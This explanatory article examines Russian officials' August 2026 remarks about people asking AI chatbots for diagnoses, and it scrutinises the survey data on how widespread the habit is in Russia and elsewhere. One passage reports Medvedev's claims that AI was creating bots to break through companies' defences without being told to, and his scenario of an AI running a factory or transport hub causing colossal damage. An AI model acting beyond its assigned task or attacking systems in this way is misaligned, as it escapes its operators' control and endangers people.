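# Russian officials on citizens who ask AI for a diagnosis instead of a doctor

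## What did Medvedev and Oseevsky say in August 2026?

On 12 August 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, chairman of Russia's ruling party, United Russia, said that many people now ask artificial intelligence (AI), not doctors, about a diagnosis. Earlier in the same meeting, Mikhail Oseevsky, president of the telecommunications company Rostelecom, had said that Russians describe their pains to AI programs, many of them foreign, and suggested that the health ministry should have a portal for such questions. This habit has spread in many countries since chatbots reached the general public in late 2022. A person who feels unwell or has laboratory results in hand can type a question and get a fluent answer within seconds, at any hour and often for free.

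These answers come from language models, which developers train on a very large body of text. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the word that actually follows slightly more likely next time. After an enormous number of these steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It writes answers the same way, one word (strictly, one fragment of a word) at a time. Further training on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own attempts makes it useful for answering questions. Russians often call any program of this kind a *neiroset*, or "neural network", after the mathematical structure inside it.

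A chatbot is a service that lets the public talk to a language model. The American company OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and a Chinese company called DeepSeek makes the chatbot of the same name. The best-known Russian chatbots are Alice, from the technology company Yandex, and GigaChat, from the bank Sber. The only information a chatbot has about a user's health is what the user types or uploads. It can ask follow-up questions, but it cannot press on a stomach or take into account a symptom that the user does not think worth mentioning.

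### The meeting and the speakers

Medvedev was meeting United Russia's expert council about the nearly finished "people's programme", the party's manifesto for the September 2026 election to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. *Medvedev Says When United Russia Will Adopt a New People's Programme* (2026), Alexei Karpenko's report for the state television news site Vesti, quoted him as telling the council that the party congress was ten days away. He said the party had received more than three million submissions from around the country and had settled the structure of the document, which would list the challenges facing Russia and the answers to them. President Vladimir Putin was to address the congress, and Medvedev asked the council to work his remarks into the final text. The day before the congress, RIA Novosti's *United Russia to Put People's Programme to a Vote on 22 August*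 (2026) reported that the last step would be a vote by the party's supreme council.

People came to this meeting to propose promises a party might make to voters. Oseevsky was making such a proposal, and Medvedev was commenting on it. Neither man was presenting research or announcing a government decision.

Medvedev was president of Russia from 2008 to 2012 and prime minister from 2012 to 2020. He chairs the party and is deputy chairman of the Security Council, which advises the president on national security. Neither post puts him in charge of health care. Oseevsky's work is closer to the subject, on the technical side. His company, the state-controlled Rostelecom, has worked for years on the systems behind Gosuslugi, the government's portal for public services. The new state portal he recommended is therefore the kind of project his own company works on.

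### The exchange

The fullest record of Medvedev's remark is *Medvedev: Many Russians Get a Diagnosis through AI, Not from a Doctor* (2026), a short news item that the state agency RIA Novosti published at 20:02 that evening. While discussing the party's initiatives for protecting digital data, Oseevsky said that Russians often share personal information with AI, telling it what hurts and asking what the diagnosis is. Medvedev then remarked that many people now put this question "not to doctors and not to colleagues, but precisely to artificial intelligence". RIA quoted nothing else from him on the subject.

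*Russians Often Turn to Neural Networks* (2026), which the business news agency Prime published half an hour later, gives Oseevsky's side of the conversation at greater length. He said that "ordinary people, all of us" were starting to ask such questions, for example when something hurts or an examination has produced certain results. People did this, he said, to avoid booking a doctor's appointment and to get some kind of answer in the course of an ordinary day.

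He then said the practice was "also not very good" because many of the language models people use are foreign. This reason fits his topic, data protection. Someone worried chiefly about wrong diagnoses would object to Russian models too.

In Prime's account, Oseevsky turned to medicine only after that. He said that talking to a neural network should not replace an examination. He then said he would like to see a model that specialists had trained specifically to work with medical data, and described the ministry portal, where people could get quick answers to simple questions. So he accepted that people would keep asking AI about their health, but wanted them to use a system designed for it.

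Prime's quotation has an ellipsis just before the words about foreign models, so "also not very good" may refer to something the agency cut. RIA and Prime are not independent sources, since both belong to the state media group Rossiya Segodnya. Their accounts agree on what Oseevsky was talking about, but only RIA's includes Medvedev's sentence. The two reports also don't establish whether Medvedev made his remark before or after Oseevsky brought up the portal.

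### The quotation and the headline

RIA's headline says that many Russians make a diagnosis through AI, which goes further than Medvedev's quoted remark about people asking AI a question. Someone who asks a chatbot what is wrong can get a list of possibilities, a request for more detail or advice to see a doctor instead of a diagnosis.

RIA's editors added the word "diagnosis", on which the headline depends, to Medvedev's quotation. He said "this question", and they noted in brackets that he meant the question of a diagnosis. The addition is reasonable, because RIA reported that Oseevsky had mentioned diagnosis immediately beforehand.

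The headline also left out Medvedev's mention of colleagues. The reference is a little obscure, but he most likely meant the habit of describing symptoms to people at work and hearing what helped them. If so, he was saying that AI has replaced advice from both doctors and colleagues. That is a milder claim than the headline's, because asking a chatbot instead of a colleague does not keep anyone from seeing a doctor.

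The headline's stronger claim spread quickly. RIA's short AI-generated summary, placed above the article, repeated it as something Medvedev had noted. At 20:24, twenty-two minutes after RIA, the Moscow city news channel Moscow 24 used the same wording for its own headline, *Medvedev Says Many Russians Get a Diagnosis through AI* (2026). The two outlets also paraphrased Oseevsky differently. RIA wrote that Russians "often" share personal information with AI, while Moscow 24 wrote that they do so "more and more often", which implies a trend. Oseevsky's quoted words partly support this, since he spoke of people *starting* to ask such questions, but he gave no earlier level for comparison.

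Neither agency reported a figure or a source for "many", and the word is hard to refute because it covers such a wide range. Russia has more than 140 million inhabitants, so if only one in twenty had ever asked a chatbot about a symptom, that would be about seven million people, which most speakers would call many. They could also say "many" if the share were one half. Those two situations are quite different for health policy, and Medvedev said nothing that helps to choose between them. In the quoted sentence, he also didn't judge the practice or tell anyone to stop.

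### Asking, self-diagnosis and substitution

The statements made that evening conflate asking a chatbot about health, diagnosing oneself, and using a chatbot in place of a doctor.

If a man has a burning pain behind the breastbone and asks a chatbot what might cause it, he is only asking about his health. If he then decides from the answer that he has acid reflux and buys an antacid, he is self-diagnosing, which means deciding what illness he has without a clinician's assessment. People did this long before computers, using household medical guides and advice from relatives, and later did it with search engines.

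Whether the man has also engaged in substitution depends on what he would have done without the chatbot, which nobody can observe directly. The chat replaced a medical visit if he would otherwise have gone to the local clinic, but not if he would have waited for the pain to pass or asked a colleague. A chatbot can also lead him to seek care he might not otherwise have sought, for example by telling him that chest pain may be a heart attack and that he should call an ambulance.

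People can also use a chatbot alongside a doctor's visit. Oseevsky's second example, asking about examination results, may be such a case. Someone who asks this has already been examined and may well have an appointment to discuss the results. Using a chatbot to understand the terms beforehand doesn't replace that appointment unless the person relies on it to decide the appointment is unnecessary.

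Under these distinctions, the statements make different claims. In RIA's paraphrase, Oseevsky said that people tell AI what hurts and ask for a diagnosis, which is a claim about asking. Prime reported him as saying that they do this to avoid booking a doctor. That is a claim about substitution, because it makes the avoided visit the motive. In its headline, RIA asserts both self-diagnosis and substitution. Medvedev's sentence is the hardest to classify. "Not to doctors" suggests that a doctor would otherwise have received the question, but it could equally mean that people now ask the chatbot first and a doctor second.

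The claims also need different evidence. A survey can measure how many people have asked a chatbot about their health. To find out how many did so instead of seeing a doctor, researchers have to estimate visits that did not happen, which they can do only by asking people what they would have done otherwise or by comparing groups with and without access to the chatbot. Even if many people ask chatbots about their health, that by itself is little evidence of how many patients doctors have lost.

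### The doctors' warning of the same day

The politicians' remarks and a medical warning both appeared in Russian news on 12 August, but their timing suggests they were not parts of one campaign. Maria Feshchuk's *Russians Warned of the Danger of Consulting AI Instead of Seeing a Doctor* (2026) appeared on Vesti at 08:45, with comments from doctors in Altai Krai, a region in southern Siberia. One of them had seen a patient refuse cancer surgery after consulting a neural network. RIA reported from the expert council some ten hours later, at 18:41, in *United Russia Will Adopt a New People's Programme at Its Congress* (2026).

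The Altai story was already a day old by then. Elena Murza had covered it in *A Doctor from Altai Krai* (2026), published on the afternoon of 11 August in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. She credited an interview that the region's chief oncologist, Igor Vikhlyanov, had given to the website of the weekly Argumenty i Fakty, so the warning began with a regional doctor talking about his own patients. Someone at the party meeting may have read the story, but neither RIA nor Prime reported any mention of it there.

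### Medvedev's other remarks on AI

Medvedev often talks about AI, usually about broader issues than medical diagnosis. Thirteen minutes before its item on diagnosis, RIA published another from the same evening, with a headline about the danger AI poses to all humanity.

Medvedev returned to the large dangers of AI on 28 August, at a meeting with participants in a festival of new media. RIA Novosti's *Medvedev Warns of the Risks of Losing Control over AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was already joining forces with its "possible partners" and creating bots to break through companies' defences, although nobody had given it that task. He said AI was still beyond comprehension and expected many surprises from it in the coming years, both good and bad. RIA Novosti's *Medvedev Points to the Hostility of Western AI Companies towards Russia* (2026) reports that he also said that day that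 the biggest Western AI companies carry out their governments' policies and are hostile to Russia. Of his remarks, this one comes closest to Oseevsky's. If he is right, a Russian who describes an illness to an American chatbot is telling a hostile company about it, and the chatbot's nationality matters whether or not its medical advice is sound.

By 14 September Medvedev sounded less alarmed about human extinction. In a post titled "On AI and the end of the world" he called the prospect of AI destroying humanity hazy. Sergei Kuznetsov's *Medvedev Describes a Catastrophe That AI Could Provoke* (2026) quoted a scenario that Medvedev considered realistic, in which an AI program running a large factory or transport hub causes colossal damage, for instance by making aircraft collide or destroying a nuclear power station, and the victims sue its creators for billions. Medvedev argued that such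 lawsuits are what developers really fear. He added that states should agree on principles for using AI, but that corporate greed and human passions make this impossible, as the radio station Govorit Moskva reported in *Dmitry Medvedev Calls the Prospect of Humanity's Death from AI Hazy*.

Medvedev made his most similar remark on 10 November, when he spoke about schools and universities to the presidium of the presidential council on science and education. He said everyone understands how convenient it is to get answers to all kinds of questions from AI, and everyone has learned to do it easily. Govorit Moskva's *Medvedev: The Spread of AI Poses Serious Challenges for Education* (2026) reports that he went on to say nobody prepares a presentation by hand any more, and warned against letting creative ability and independent thought disappear. He named both the attraction of AI in education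 and the harm he feared, whereas the sentence RIA quoted in August named neither for people who consult AI about their health.

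## How many people ask AI about their health, in Russia and elsewhere?

Medvedev was right to say "many" if he meant people who ask AI about their health. Even a very low estimate from Russian data is nearly four million adults. Survey results vary widely. In a survey that Vesti reported nine days after the meeting, 23% of participants had asked AI about health in the past year. In another, which the newspaper Kommersant reported in December, almost 85% had. Neither figure measures how many people stayed away from a doctor as a result.

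Two results this far apart can't both describe the country. Pollsters can generalise most safely from a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. If they get one by dialling random telephone numbers, for example, they can calculate how far chance alone is likely to move a result from the true figure. With 1,250 respondents, that margin is just under three percentage points. The calculation doesn't work if people volunteer through a link on a website or a message in an app, because those who care about the subject answer more readily, and adding more volunteers doesn't remove that bias.

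### The 85% figure

Kommersant's *I Only Need to Ask the AI* (2026) reported the higher figure. Kubiki, a health platform that belongs to the insurance broker Mains, surveyed 1,250 people and found that almost 85% had asked neural networks about health over the past year.

Kubiki produced the survey, presumably at its own expense, and has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive, Pavel Ozerov, told Kommersant that AI can't replace a doctor but can act as an "arbiter", pointing out what a patient should clarify with one. He described a future in which AI analyses a person's test results and lifestyle data, flags anything unusual and suggests questions for the next appointment. A health platform could sell such a service. This doesn't make the survey wrong, but Kubiki benefits from a result showing that nearly everyone already asks AI about their health.

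The sample is a bigger problem. Kommersant's shorter news item, *Russians Are Asking Neural Networks about Health and Test Results en Masse* (2026), gives the number of respondents but not how Kubiki found them. If most were Kubiki's own customers, they already used a digital service to manage their health and would be unusually likely to try a chatbot too. Without evidence of random selection, the 85% figure describes only the 1,250 respondents, and Kommersant's phrase "almost 85% of Russians" overstates the result.

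Another of Kubiki's results may explain the "almost 85%" figure. The company asked whether answers from a neural network had ever conflicted with what a doctor had prescribed. Of the respondents, 26.9% had seen conflicts, 33% said the two had broadly agreed, 25% hadn't compared them, and 15.1% had never encountered such a contradiction. The first three groups add up to 84.9%, which matches that figure, so the last group is probably the people who never asked AI about their health.

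The match could mean that Kubiki asked directly about use and then put the non-users in the last group. It could also mean that Kubiki worked out the 85% from the question about conflicts. In that case the figure could be too high, because someone who never consulted a chatbot could truthfully answer that they hadn't compared its advice with the doctor's. If none of the people who gave that answer had used AI for health, the share of users would fall to about 60%.

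### Trust in AI and in doctors

When Kubiki asked whose recommendations people trust, 48.8% trusted doctors more, 39.3% trusted doctors and AI equally, and 11.9% trusted AI more. Kommersant led with the last group, about 150 people, but it is at least as striking that half of the respondents did not trust doctors more than AI.

Such a general question is hard to interpret because it doesn't specify an illness, a doctor or a chatbot. A respondent might be thinking of a trusted specialist, or of a hurried appointment at the local clinic where nothing was explained. Someone who rates both sources equally may trust a chatbot about vitamins and a surgeon about an operation.

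The researchers then described two situations and asked people what they would do. In one, the neural network rates the tests a doctor has ordered as excessive. About 30% of respondents would get a second opinion from another specialist, 19.4% were prepared to refuse the tests, and 7.9% would first discuss the AI's answer with their own doctor. Respondents could choose several answers, and these three shares add up to about 57%, so at least 43% chose none of them.

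In the other situation, the neural network warns that a medicine has a high risk of side effects and offers safer alternatives. Here 39.3% would talk to the doctor about the risks or the alternatives, 15.8% would switch to another drug on their own, and 8.3% would stop taking the medicine. Many more people would consult their doctor about the medicine than about the tests. Perhaps they see changing a drug as more serious, but the two questions also offered different answers to choose from, which may explain part of the gap.

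The 19.4% and 15.8% come from questions about imagined situations. They show that a sizeable minority of this sample find it acceptable to overrule a doctor on a chatbot's advice, but they don't measure how many people skip tests or abandon medicines. People who say they would refuse a test don't have the referral in front of them or a relative telling them to go. They may answer more boldly than they would act, or less boldly if they are embarrassed to admit that they would ignore a doctor. Better evidence would come from clinic records of cancelled tests, or from the experience of the 26.9% of respondents, roughly 340 people, who had actually seen a chatbot contradict a prescription.

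Kommersant also reports, in a caption, that 3.6% were ready to look for doctors or clinics based on a diagnosis that AI had suggested. These people have diagnosed themselves, or come close to it, but they still intend to see a doctor, and the chatbot affects which one they choose.

### The 23% figure

The lower estimate comes from the social network Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail, a popular science site. Alexander Telyashev's *Russians Say Whom They Trust on Health Matters* (2026), published by Vesti on 21 August, reports that 23% of participants had asked AI about health in the past year, 18% use neural networks to look for additional information, and 19% had begun using AI more often for health information over the past few years.

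Vesti doesn't give this survey's sample size or method, and the organisers supplied the results to the press themselves, as CNews noted in *Russians Say Whose Health Information They Trust* (2026). If they recruited people through Odnoklassniki, the sample probably contains too many older Russians, who favour that network and tend to use new technology less. That would lower the result, whereas recruiting through a health platform would raise Kubiki's.

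Both surveys asked about health in general over the past year, so the reported wording explains little of the gap. The layout of the questionnaires may explain more, because people tend to tick fewer items on a long list than they would confirm if asked about each one separately. People also disagree about what counts as asking AI. Some may count reading the AI-written answers that search engines now show above or beside their links, while others may count only conversations with a chatbot.

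If half of Russian adults ask AI about health, Kubiki would have had to be almost six times as likely to include someone who asks as someone who doesn't to arrive at 85%. Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail would have had to be more than three times as likely to include someone who doesn't ask as someone who does to arrive at 23%. Samples can be this skewed when people choose whether to take part.

The most useful result in the August survey concerns a new symptom that is not an emergency. Participants could evidently choose more than one response, because the shares add up to more than 100%:

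- 43% would wait to see whether it passed;
- 42% would look it up in a search engine;
- 19% would go straight to a doctor;
- 15% would be ready to ask AI.

Few of these people, then, see a doctor first for a minor complaint. The main alternatives to a chatbot are waiting and using a search engine, and search engines are still nearly three times as popular as chatbots. This fits the milder reading of Medvedev's remark about doctors and colleagues, since many of the people asking a chatbot would not have gone to a doctor anyway, at least not yet.

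The same two organisations had asked about trust in June. According to Varvara Koshechkina's *Russians Describe the Technologies That Help Them Monitor Their Health* (2026) on the news site Lenta.ru, only 19% of respondents were ready to rely on AI to analyse medical data, while 59% trusted medical devices they use at home, 52% trusted regular check-ups and 42% trusted the apps of official clinics. Lenta.ru gives no sample size either.

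The 19% is lower than the half of respondents Kubiki found who trust AI at least as much as a doctor, partly because the questions covered different tasks. Analysing medical data sounds like reading a scan or a blood test, where a mistake could be serious, while a "recommendation" may be advice to drink more water. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the remaining gap.

The June participants had little trust in today's AI but still expected a lot of it. When they chose the most promising technologies of the future, 48% picked AI in medicine, ahead of new drugs for age-related diseases at 44%, CNews reported in *Russians Say Which Technologies They Trust with Their Health* (2026). Someone can hope that hospitals will use AI well and still refuse to share their own test results now. *Russians Rate Their Level of Trust in AI* (Lenta.ru, November 2026) covered another survey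 by the same organisers, in which people saw AI mainly as an assistant under human control.

### How many Russians use AI at all?

The share of people who use AI at all sets an upper limit on the share who ask it about their health. The best Russian figure for general use comes from *Neural Networks in Our Lives* (2026), by VTsIOM, a large state-owned polling organisation. VTsIOM found that 78% of Russian internet users had used neural networks in the past year, up from 73% in 2025.

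VTsIOM's method is much stronger than those of the health surveys. RIA Novosti reported that the pollster questioned 3,209 adults online on 25–27 June, with a margin of error of up to 1.7 percentage points. The participants belong to a standing panel, VTsIOM-Online. According to Smak, Karpova and colleagues (2026) in *Opinion Monitoring*, interviewers for VTsIOM's daily telephone survey dial random mobile numbers and invite the people they reach to join the panel. VTsIOM then weights the answers to correct for unequal chances of selection and for differences in age and other characteristics. Nobody joins the panel by clicking on a link about AI, though the absence of people who never answer unknown numbers can still distort the results.

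The 78% includes people who used AI for any purpose, such as writing an email, making a picture or explaining a school exercise, and people who tried a chatbot only once. VTsIOM also found that 58% used neural networks at least once a week. RIA reported this as 58% of respondents, but it must be 58% of users, because RIA listed another 23% who used neural networks one to three times a month and 13% who did so less often. Together the three groups make 94%, more than the 78% who had used them at all. Weekly users are therefore about 45% of Russians online.

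RIA's list of tasks did not include health. It did include searching for information, for which 71% used Alice, and getting advice on everyday matters, for which 46% did. A question about a sore throat could fit either category. People usually chose DeepSeek to explain difficult subjects simply, write texts and work with data. If people treat minor health complaints as everyday matters, many of their questions go to Alice, a Russian service, which is relevant to Oseevsky's worry about foreign models.

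People have broadened the 78% figure as they repeated it. VTsIOM was describing internet users' use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request. RIA's headline applied the figure to "Russians", and in September Kirill Rodin, who handles VTsIOM's relations with government bodies, widened it again. Anastasia Balabanova's *A Neural Network Made the Diagnosis* (2026) on the site Regions.ru reports him as saying that 78% of Russians use neural networks in some form, both directly through chatbots and indirectly through energy, transport and industry. But people in an opinion poll can't report indirect use, such as how a power company runs its grid.

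The poll doesn't show that almost four in five Russians consult AI about illness, though a reader could easily conclude this from seeing the 78% alongside Rodin's warning about people who treat themselves on AI's advice. The 78% is the share of internet users who had used a neural network for anything, so the poll does rule out Kubiki's 85% as an estimate of how many Russians had used one for health. Kubiki's results came out five months later, and AI use was still growing, but VTsIOM's figure had taken about half a year to rise by five points. Even at that pace, nearly every user in the country would have had to ask about health.

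The mobile operator Beeline estimates far lower use. Its analysts concluded from anonymised data for the first three months of the year that one Russian in nine uses AI, according to www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026). Among those users, 67% used Alice, 29% DeepSeek and 7% ChatGPT. The shares add up to 103%, presumably because some people use more than one service.

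Beeline's one in nine is 11%, about a seventh of VTsIOM's figure. An operator may miss people who use AI over home broadband, on a work computer or inside a search engine, and a three-month window includes fewer occasional users than a year does. Surveys depend on memory and on what respondents understand by "neural network". Prime's *One in Five Russians Uses AI Almost Constantly, Poll Shows* (2026) reported another VTsIOM result, that 19% of Russian internet users interact with AI almost constantly. That is a larger share than Beeline found for all AI users. Many respondents were probably exaggerating or thinking of AI running in the background of their phones and apps.

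### A growing service

Sales and traffic data don't rely on people's memories, but companies choose what to publish. SberZdorovye, Sber's digital health company, told Kommersant that people used its AI assistant 3.6 times as often in November 2026 as in January. The most common request was to identify a possible illness from symptoms.

That is equivalent to growth of about 14% a month, far faster than the growth in AI use that VTsIOM measured. But the multiple doesn't show how many requests there were, since a rise from 1,000 to 3,600 is the same multiple as a rise from a million to 3.6 million. The increase could come from new users, more questions from existing users or a more prominent button in the app. January is also an awkward starting point, because more than a week of it is public holidays in Russia.

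Some of the new users may have switched from ChatGPT or Alice, which would add to SberZdorovye's customers but not to the number of Russians who ask AI about their health. The company's figure shows that demand for one product rose quickly in the year Medvedev spoke, which is consistent with Oseevsky's account of people *starting* to ask.

The information about requests is rarer and more valuable, because the surveys establish only that people ask about "health", which might mean diet or sleep. SberZdorovye's users most often ask what illness they might have, the question Oseevsky described. Without percentages, though, that could be most of the requests or only a quarter of them. Users of a medical assistant may also ask for a diagnosis more often than users of a general chatbot.

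### From asking AI to missing an appointment

The Russian figures can be combined to estimate how many of 1,000 adults use AI and how many of those then miss a medical visit. *The Internet Has Become a Norm of Life for Russians* (Higher School of Economics, 2026) reports that 92% of households had internet access in 2025. If the same share of individuals are online, that is about 920 of the 1,000. This is slightly high, since some people in connected homes may never use the internet. Applying VTsIOM's figure of 78% to those 920 gives about 720 people who used a neural network in the past year.

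Estimates of how many people asked AI about their health differ. Applying the 23% from the August survey to the 920 people online gives about 210. Kubiki's 85% would give about 780, which is more than the 720 who used AI for any purpose. The upper limit is therefore 720, which would mean that every user had asked about health.

The available Russian surveys don't separate people who want a diagnosis from people who ask about diet, a drug's side effects or the meaning of a term. SberZdorovye's most common request suggests that diagnosis is an important part of the total, but doesn't show its share. This example assumes it is half.

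The last step, substitution, requires knowing what people would have done without the chatbot. The August survey provides only limited evidence of this. In it, 19% said they would take a new, non-urgent symptom straight to a doctor. If people who ask AI for a diagnosis are similar, about one in five of them gave up a prompt visit. But they might be more worried than average, and so more likely to have booked an appointment. The upper estimate below therefore assumes one in two.

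| Group | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,000 | 1,000 | Starting point |
| Online | 920 | 920 | Higher School of Economics, from households |
| Used a neural network in the past year | 720 | 720 | VTsIOM |
| Asked AI about health | 210 | 720 | August survey in Vesti; upper limit from VTsIOM |
| Wanted a diagnosis | 105 | 360 | Assumption: half |
| Asked in place of a visit | 21 | 180 | Assumption: one in five, or one in two |

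The result is that 2% to 18% of Russia's roughly 115 million adults, or between 2.4 million and about 21 million people, used AI in place of a medical visit at least once in a year. The range is wide mostly because data is lacking. The true figure could lie outside it, because the assumed shares are only examples.

The number who *asked* is more certain. The lower estimate of 210 in 1,000 corresponds to about 24 million adults. A sceptic could instead start from Beeline's figure of one in nine and assume that 23 of every 78 AI users ask about health, as in the other sources. That gives about 3% of adults, or nearly four million people. Medvedev could reasonably call either number "many".

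The last row of the table also isn't a net count of lost appointments, because chatbots lead some people to see a doctor. Doctors could be seeing more patients overall even if millions of people had replaced a visit with a chat.

VTsIOM could collect much of the missing data by asking its panel what they wanted to know the last time they consulted AI about their health, and what they would have done without it. The answers would still depend on memory and imagination, but they would be about a real event and come from a probability sample.

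### The United States

American pollsters have measured the habit better. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 32% of US adults use AI for health information. The polling company Gallup, working with the nonprofit group West Health, put the share at about one in four. Both organisations usually survey people recruited at random, and their results are close enough to suggest the right order of magnitude. The wording of the questions could explain the remaining difference, because more people say yes if a question covers a longer period, or if it mentions mental health, diet and medicines as well as illness.

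Gallup's respondents mostly used AI to supplement professional care, perhaps by looking up a symptom before an appointment or going over the doctor's explanation afterwards. If a quarter of adults use AI for health questions and more than half of them use it this way, less than an eighth of adults use it mainly as a replacement. The Russian surveys contain no comparable result. If Russians behave like Americans, Gallup's result makes the lower half of the range in the table look more plausible.

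In a survey by Ohio State University, 51% of respondents said they had relied on AI for an important health decision without a professional. This figure is far higher than the other two and at first sight contradicts them. Relying on AI for a health decision without a professional is narrower than using it for health information, so if the same people were asked about both, fewer should report relying on it for a decision.

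So the 51% can't be a subset of KFF's 32%. The two surveys must have differed in their respondents, their period or how people understood the question. "Relied on" could cover anything from following a chatbot's treatment plan to glancing at an AI summary above search results. Respondents also decide for themselves what is "important", and some may count choosing a cold remedy or a diet. "Without a professional" doesn't establish that they would otherwise have seen a doctor, since many people make such choices without consulting anyone. The Ohio State figure suggests that many Americans believe they have acted on AI's advice alone, but it is poor evidence that half of them have replaced a doctor with AI.

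In October, the Russian marketing site Sostav.ru reported on another American survey under the headline *60% of Users Trust Chatbots' Advice More Than Doctors* (2026). The polling company Talker Research had questioned Americans who already consult AI about medical matters, and about 60% of them said they were ready to trust a chatbot's recommendation even if it contradicted a doctor's advice. A reader who saw only the headline could take this for a finding about Russians, or about everyone who uses a chatbot.

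About 63% of the same people had followed AI's health advice without first consulting a professional, and 28% checked its answers less than half of the time. Among millennial parents who ask AI about medical matters, 58% had followed its recommendations without consulting a doctor first. Fifty-nine percent of respondents later found that information from AI didn't quite fit their situation, and 49% had already acted on it. In addition, 22% wrongly thought that AI took their medical history into account even if they hadn't provided it.

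These percentages are smaller as shares of the whole population. If 32% of American adults use AI for health, as KFF found, then Talker Research's 63% amounts to about 20% of all adults. With Gallup's one in four, it is about 16%. Both estimates assume that Talker Research's respondents are typical of AI users. They are less than half of Ohio State's 51%, even though following any health advice is a looser standard than relying on AI for an important decision.

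Direct comparisons between Russia and the United States exist only for AI in general. For *AI That Worries (Americans) and Inspires (Russians)* (2026), VTsIOM put questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to Russian internet users. The spread of AI excited 21% of the Russians and 10% of the Americans. Among the Russians, 41% rated AI's benefits to society highly and 52% rated its risks highly, compared with 25% and 57% of the Americans. Asked how often they interacted with AI, 19% of the Russians and 5% of the Americans said almost constantly.

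This evidence gives little reason to expect Russians to ask AI about health much less often than Americans do. The August survey's sample is unknown, but its 23% is more believable because it is only a little below Gallup's figure. Enthusiasm for AI is a weak guide to how often people ask it about health, because people in a country with easier access to a free clinic may like AI more but need its medical advice less.

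### Poland

In a survey for the Polish public opinion research centre CBOS, 64% of respondents had not used tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini in the previous three months (Daria Litwin and Zuzanna Czarnecka, *The use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). So at most 36% of Poles could have asked one of these tools about their health during that time.

The gap between Poland's 36% and Russia's 78% is partly due to differences between the surveys. CBOS asked about a three-month period, while VTsIOM asked about a year. VTsIOM's figure also excludes Russians who are not online, and respondents may have taken its term "neural networks" to cover more products than the chatbots CBOS named.

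## Why do people ask a chatbot rather than a doctor?

The common explanation with the best evidence is that many Russians were putting off seeing a doctor long before chatbots existed, and a chatbot is now one of the easiest places to ask a question in the meantime. The shortage of doctors also contributes, mainly for people who need a specialist or live far from a city. Distrust of doctors seems to matter less.

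### Convenience

According to Oseevsky, people ask a chatbot because they want an answer without booking an appointment. A visit to a state clinic is free under compulsory health insurance, but the patient has to find a slot, travel, wait in a corridor and perhaps miss work. For a mild rash, that may be more trouble than the answer is worth. Asking a chatbot takes a minute, so people also ask about things they would never have taken to a doctor.

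Before ChatGPT, doctors already saw patients who had treated themselves instead of seeing a doctor. *The Transformation of Medical Expertise in Russia* (2026), by the sociologists Andrei Rezaev, Natalia Tregubova and Anastasia Ivanova, reports interviews with 13 doctors in St Petersburg from 2019 and 2022. The doctors thought people treated themselves mainly because medicines were easy to get and buying them was less trouble than seeing a doctor. Some patients paid a doctor online just to write a prescription. A psychiatrist who treats addiction said patients had begun arriving after first treating themselves.

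Convenience is only part of the explanation. It accounts for a man who asks a chatbot even though a clinic ten minutes away has free appointments, but if the first appointment is three weeks away, his problem is access.

### The shortage of doctors

Russia lacks about 86,000 medical workers, Irina Ionina and Maria Kolobova reported in *An Unhealthy Situation* (2026), an article in the newspaper Izvestia. General practitioners were among the staff most in demand. Govorit Moskva, summarising the article, attributed the figures to the health ministry and put the shortage at about 23,000 doctors and 63,000 mid-level staff, such as nurses and paramedics.

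These figures may be old. The Moscow Times' *Health Ministry Loosens Hospital Regulations Amid Staffing Crisis* (2025) reports that the ministry had put the 2023 shortfall at 23,200 doctors and 63,000 other staff. Either the shortage hardly changed in three years or Izvestia reused the earlier numbers. Russian Life's *Running Out of Doctors and Nurses* (2025) attributes a third figure to the ministry, about 29,000 doctors, with the same 63,000 other staff.

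Health minister Mikhail Murashko said in July 2026 that the shortage was shrinking very strongly and that the places still affected would see a big improvement within two or three years, RIA Novosti reported. In the autumn he said there were 3,500 more medical specialists than in 2025, according to Govorit Moskva. If all of them were doctors and the need stayed constant, Russia would take six or seven years at that pace to find the missing 23,000. If the 3,500 include nurses and paramedics, closing the whole gap of 86,000 would take about 25 years. Murashko's forecast therefore requires much faster growth or a better distribution of the existing staff.

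For a person with a new symptom, the most important shortage is of district GPs, the doctors who look after everyone living in a given area. Measured against the official norm of 1,700 people per doctor, Russia has 32% too few district GPs and 13% too few district paediatricians, according to Igor Sheiman (2025) in *Staffing Shortage in Healthcare*. The average GP is therefore responsible for about 2,500 people.

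Sheiman, an economist at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow, blames how clinics are organised as well as the number of doctors. Russian district GPs treat the simplest cases themselves and refer the rest to specialists. A large city clinic has 20 or more kinds of specialist, who handle half to two-thirds of all visits. In European countries, GPs treat 80% to 95% of their patients from start to finish. A Russian with a moderately complicated complaint therefore often needs two appointments, and shares the specialist's queue with many people whose problems are simple. Patients who expect only a referral from the first appointment have less reason to book it.

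Patients at understaffed hospitals and clinics may not see a doctor at all. Regulations the health ministry published in April 2025 let the heads of these facilities give paramedics and midwives some of a doctor's duties in primary and emergency care, including prescribing medicines, The Moscow Times reported.

### Official waiting limits

Every year the government sets maximum waiting times for free care. *Maximum Waiting Times for Medical Care under Compulsory Health Insurance in 2026*, a clinic's summary of the government decree, lists limits of two hours for urgent primary care, 24 hours for a GP appointment and 14 calendar days for a specialist's consultation. Tatarstan's government repeated the 24-hour limit in its regional programme. The same clinic's earlier notice, *Maximum Waiting Times for Medical Care under Compulsory Health Insurance in 2025*, also lists a limit of 14 days for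 laboratory and instrumental tests, including ultrasound and X-rays. If doctors suspected cancer, the patient had to see a specialist within seven days.

These waits add up. Suppose a woman with recurring stomach pain sees a GP after one day and a gastroenterologist 14 days later. The gastroenterologist orders a test, and she has it after another 14 days. That takes 29 days without anyone breaking a rule, and she may still need an appointment to discuss the result. A chatbot will offer an explanation on the first day and another when the result arrives.

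If clinics keep to the limits, a patient with a new symptom can see a GP the next day, so a shortage of doctors does little to explain why they would ask a chatbot. It better explains questions about test results, Oseevsky's second example, because the patient may wait two weeks for someone qualified to interpret them.

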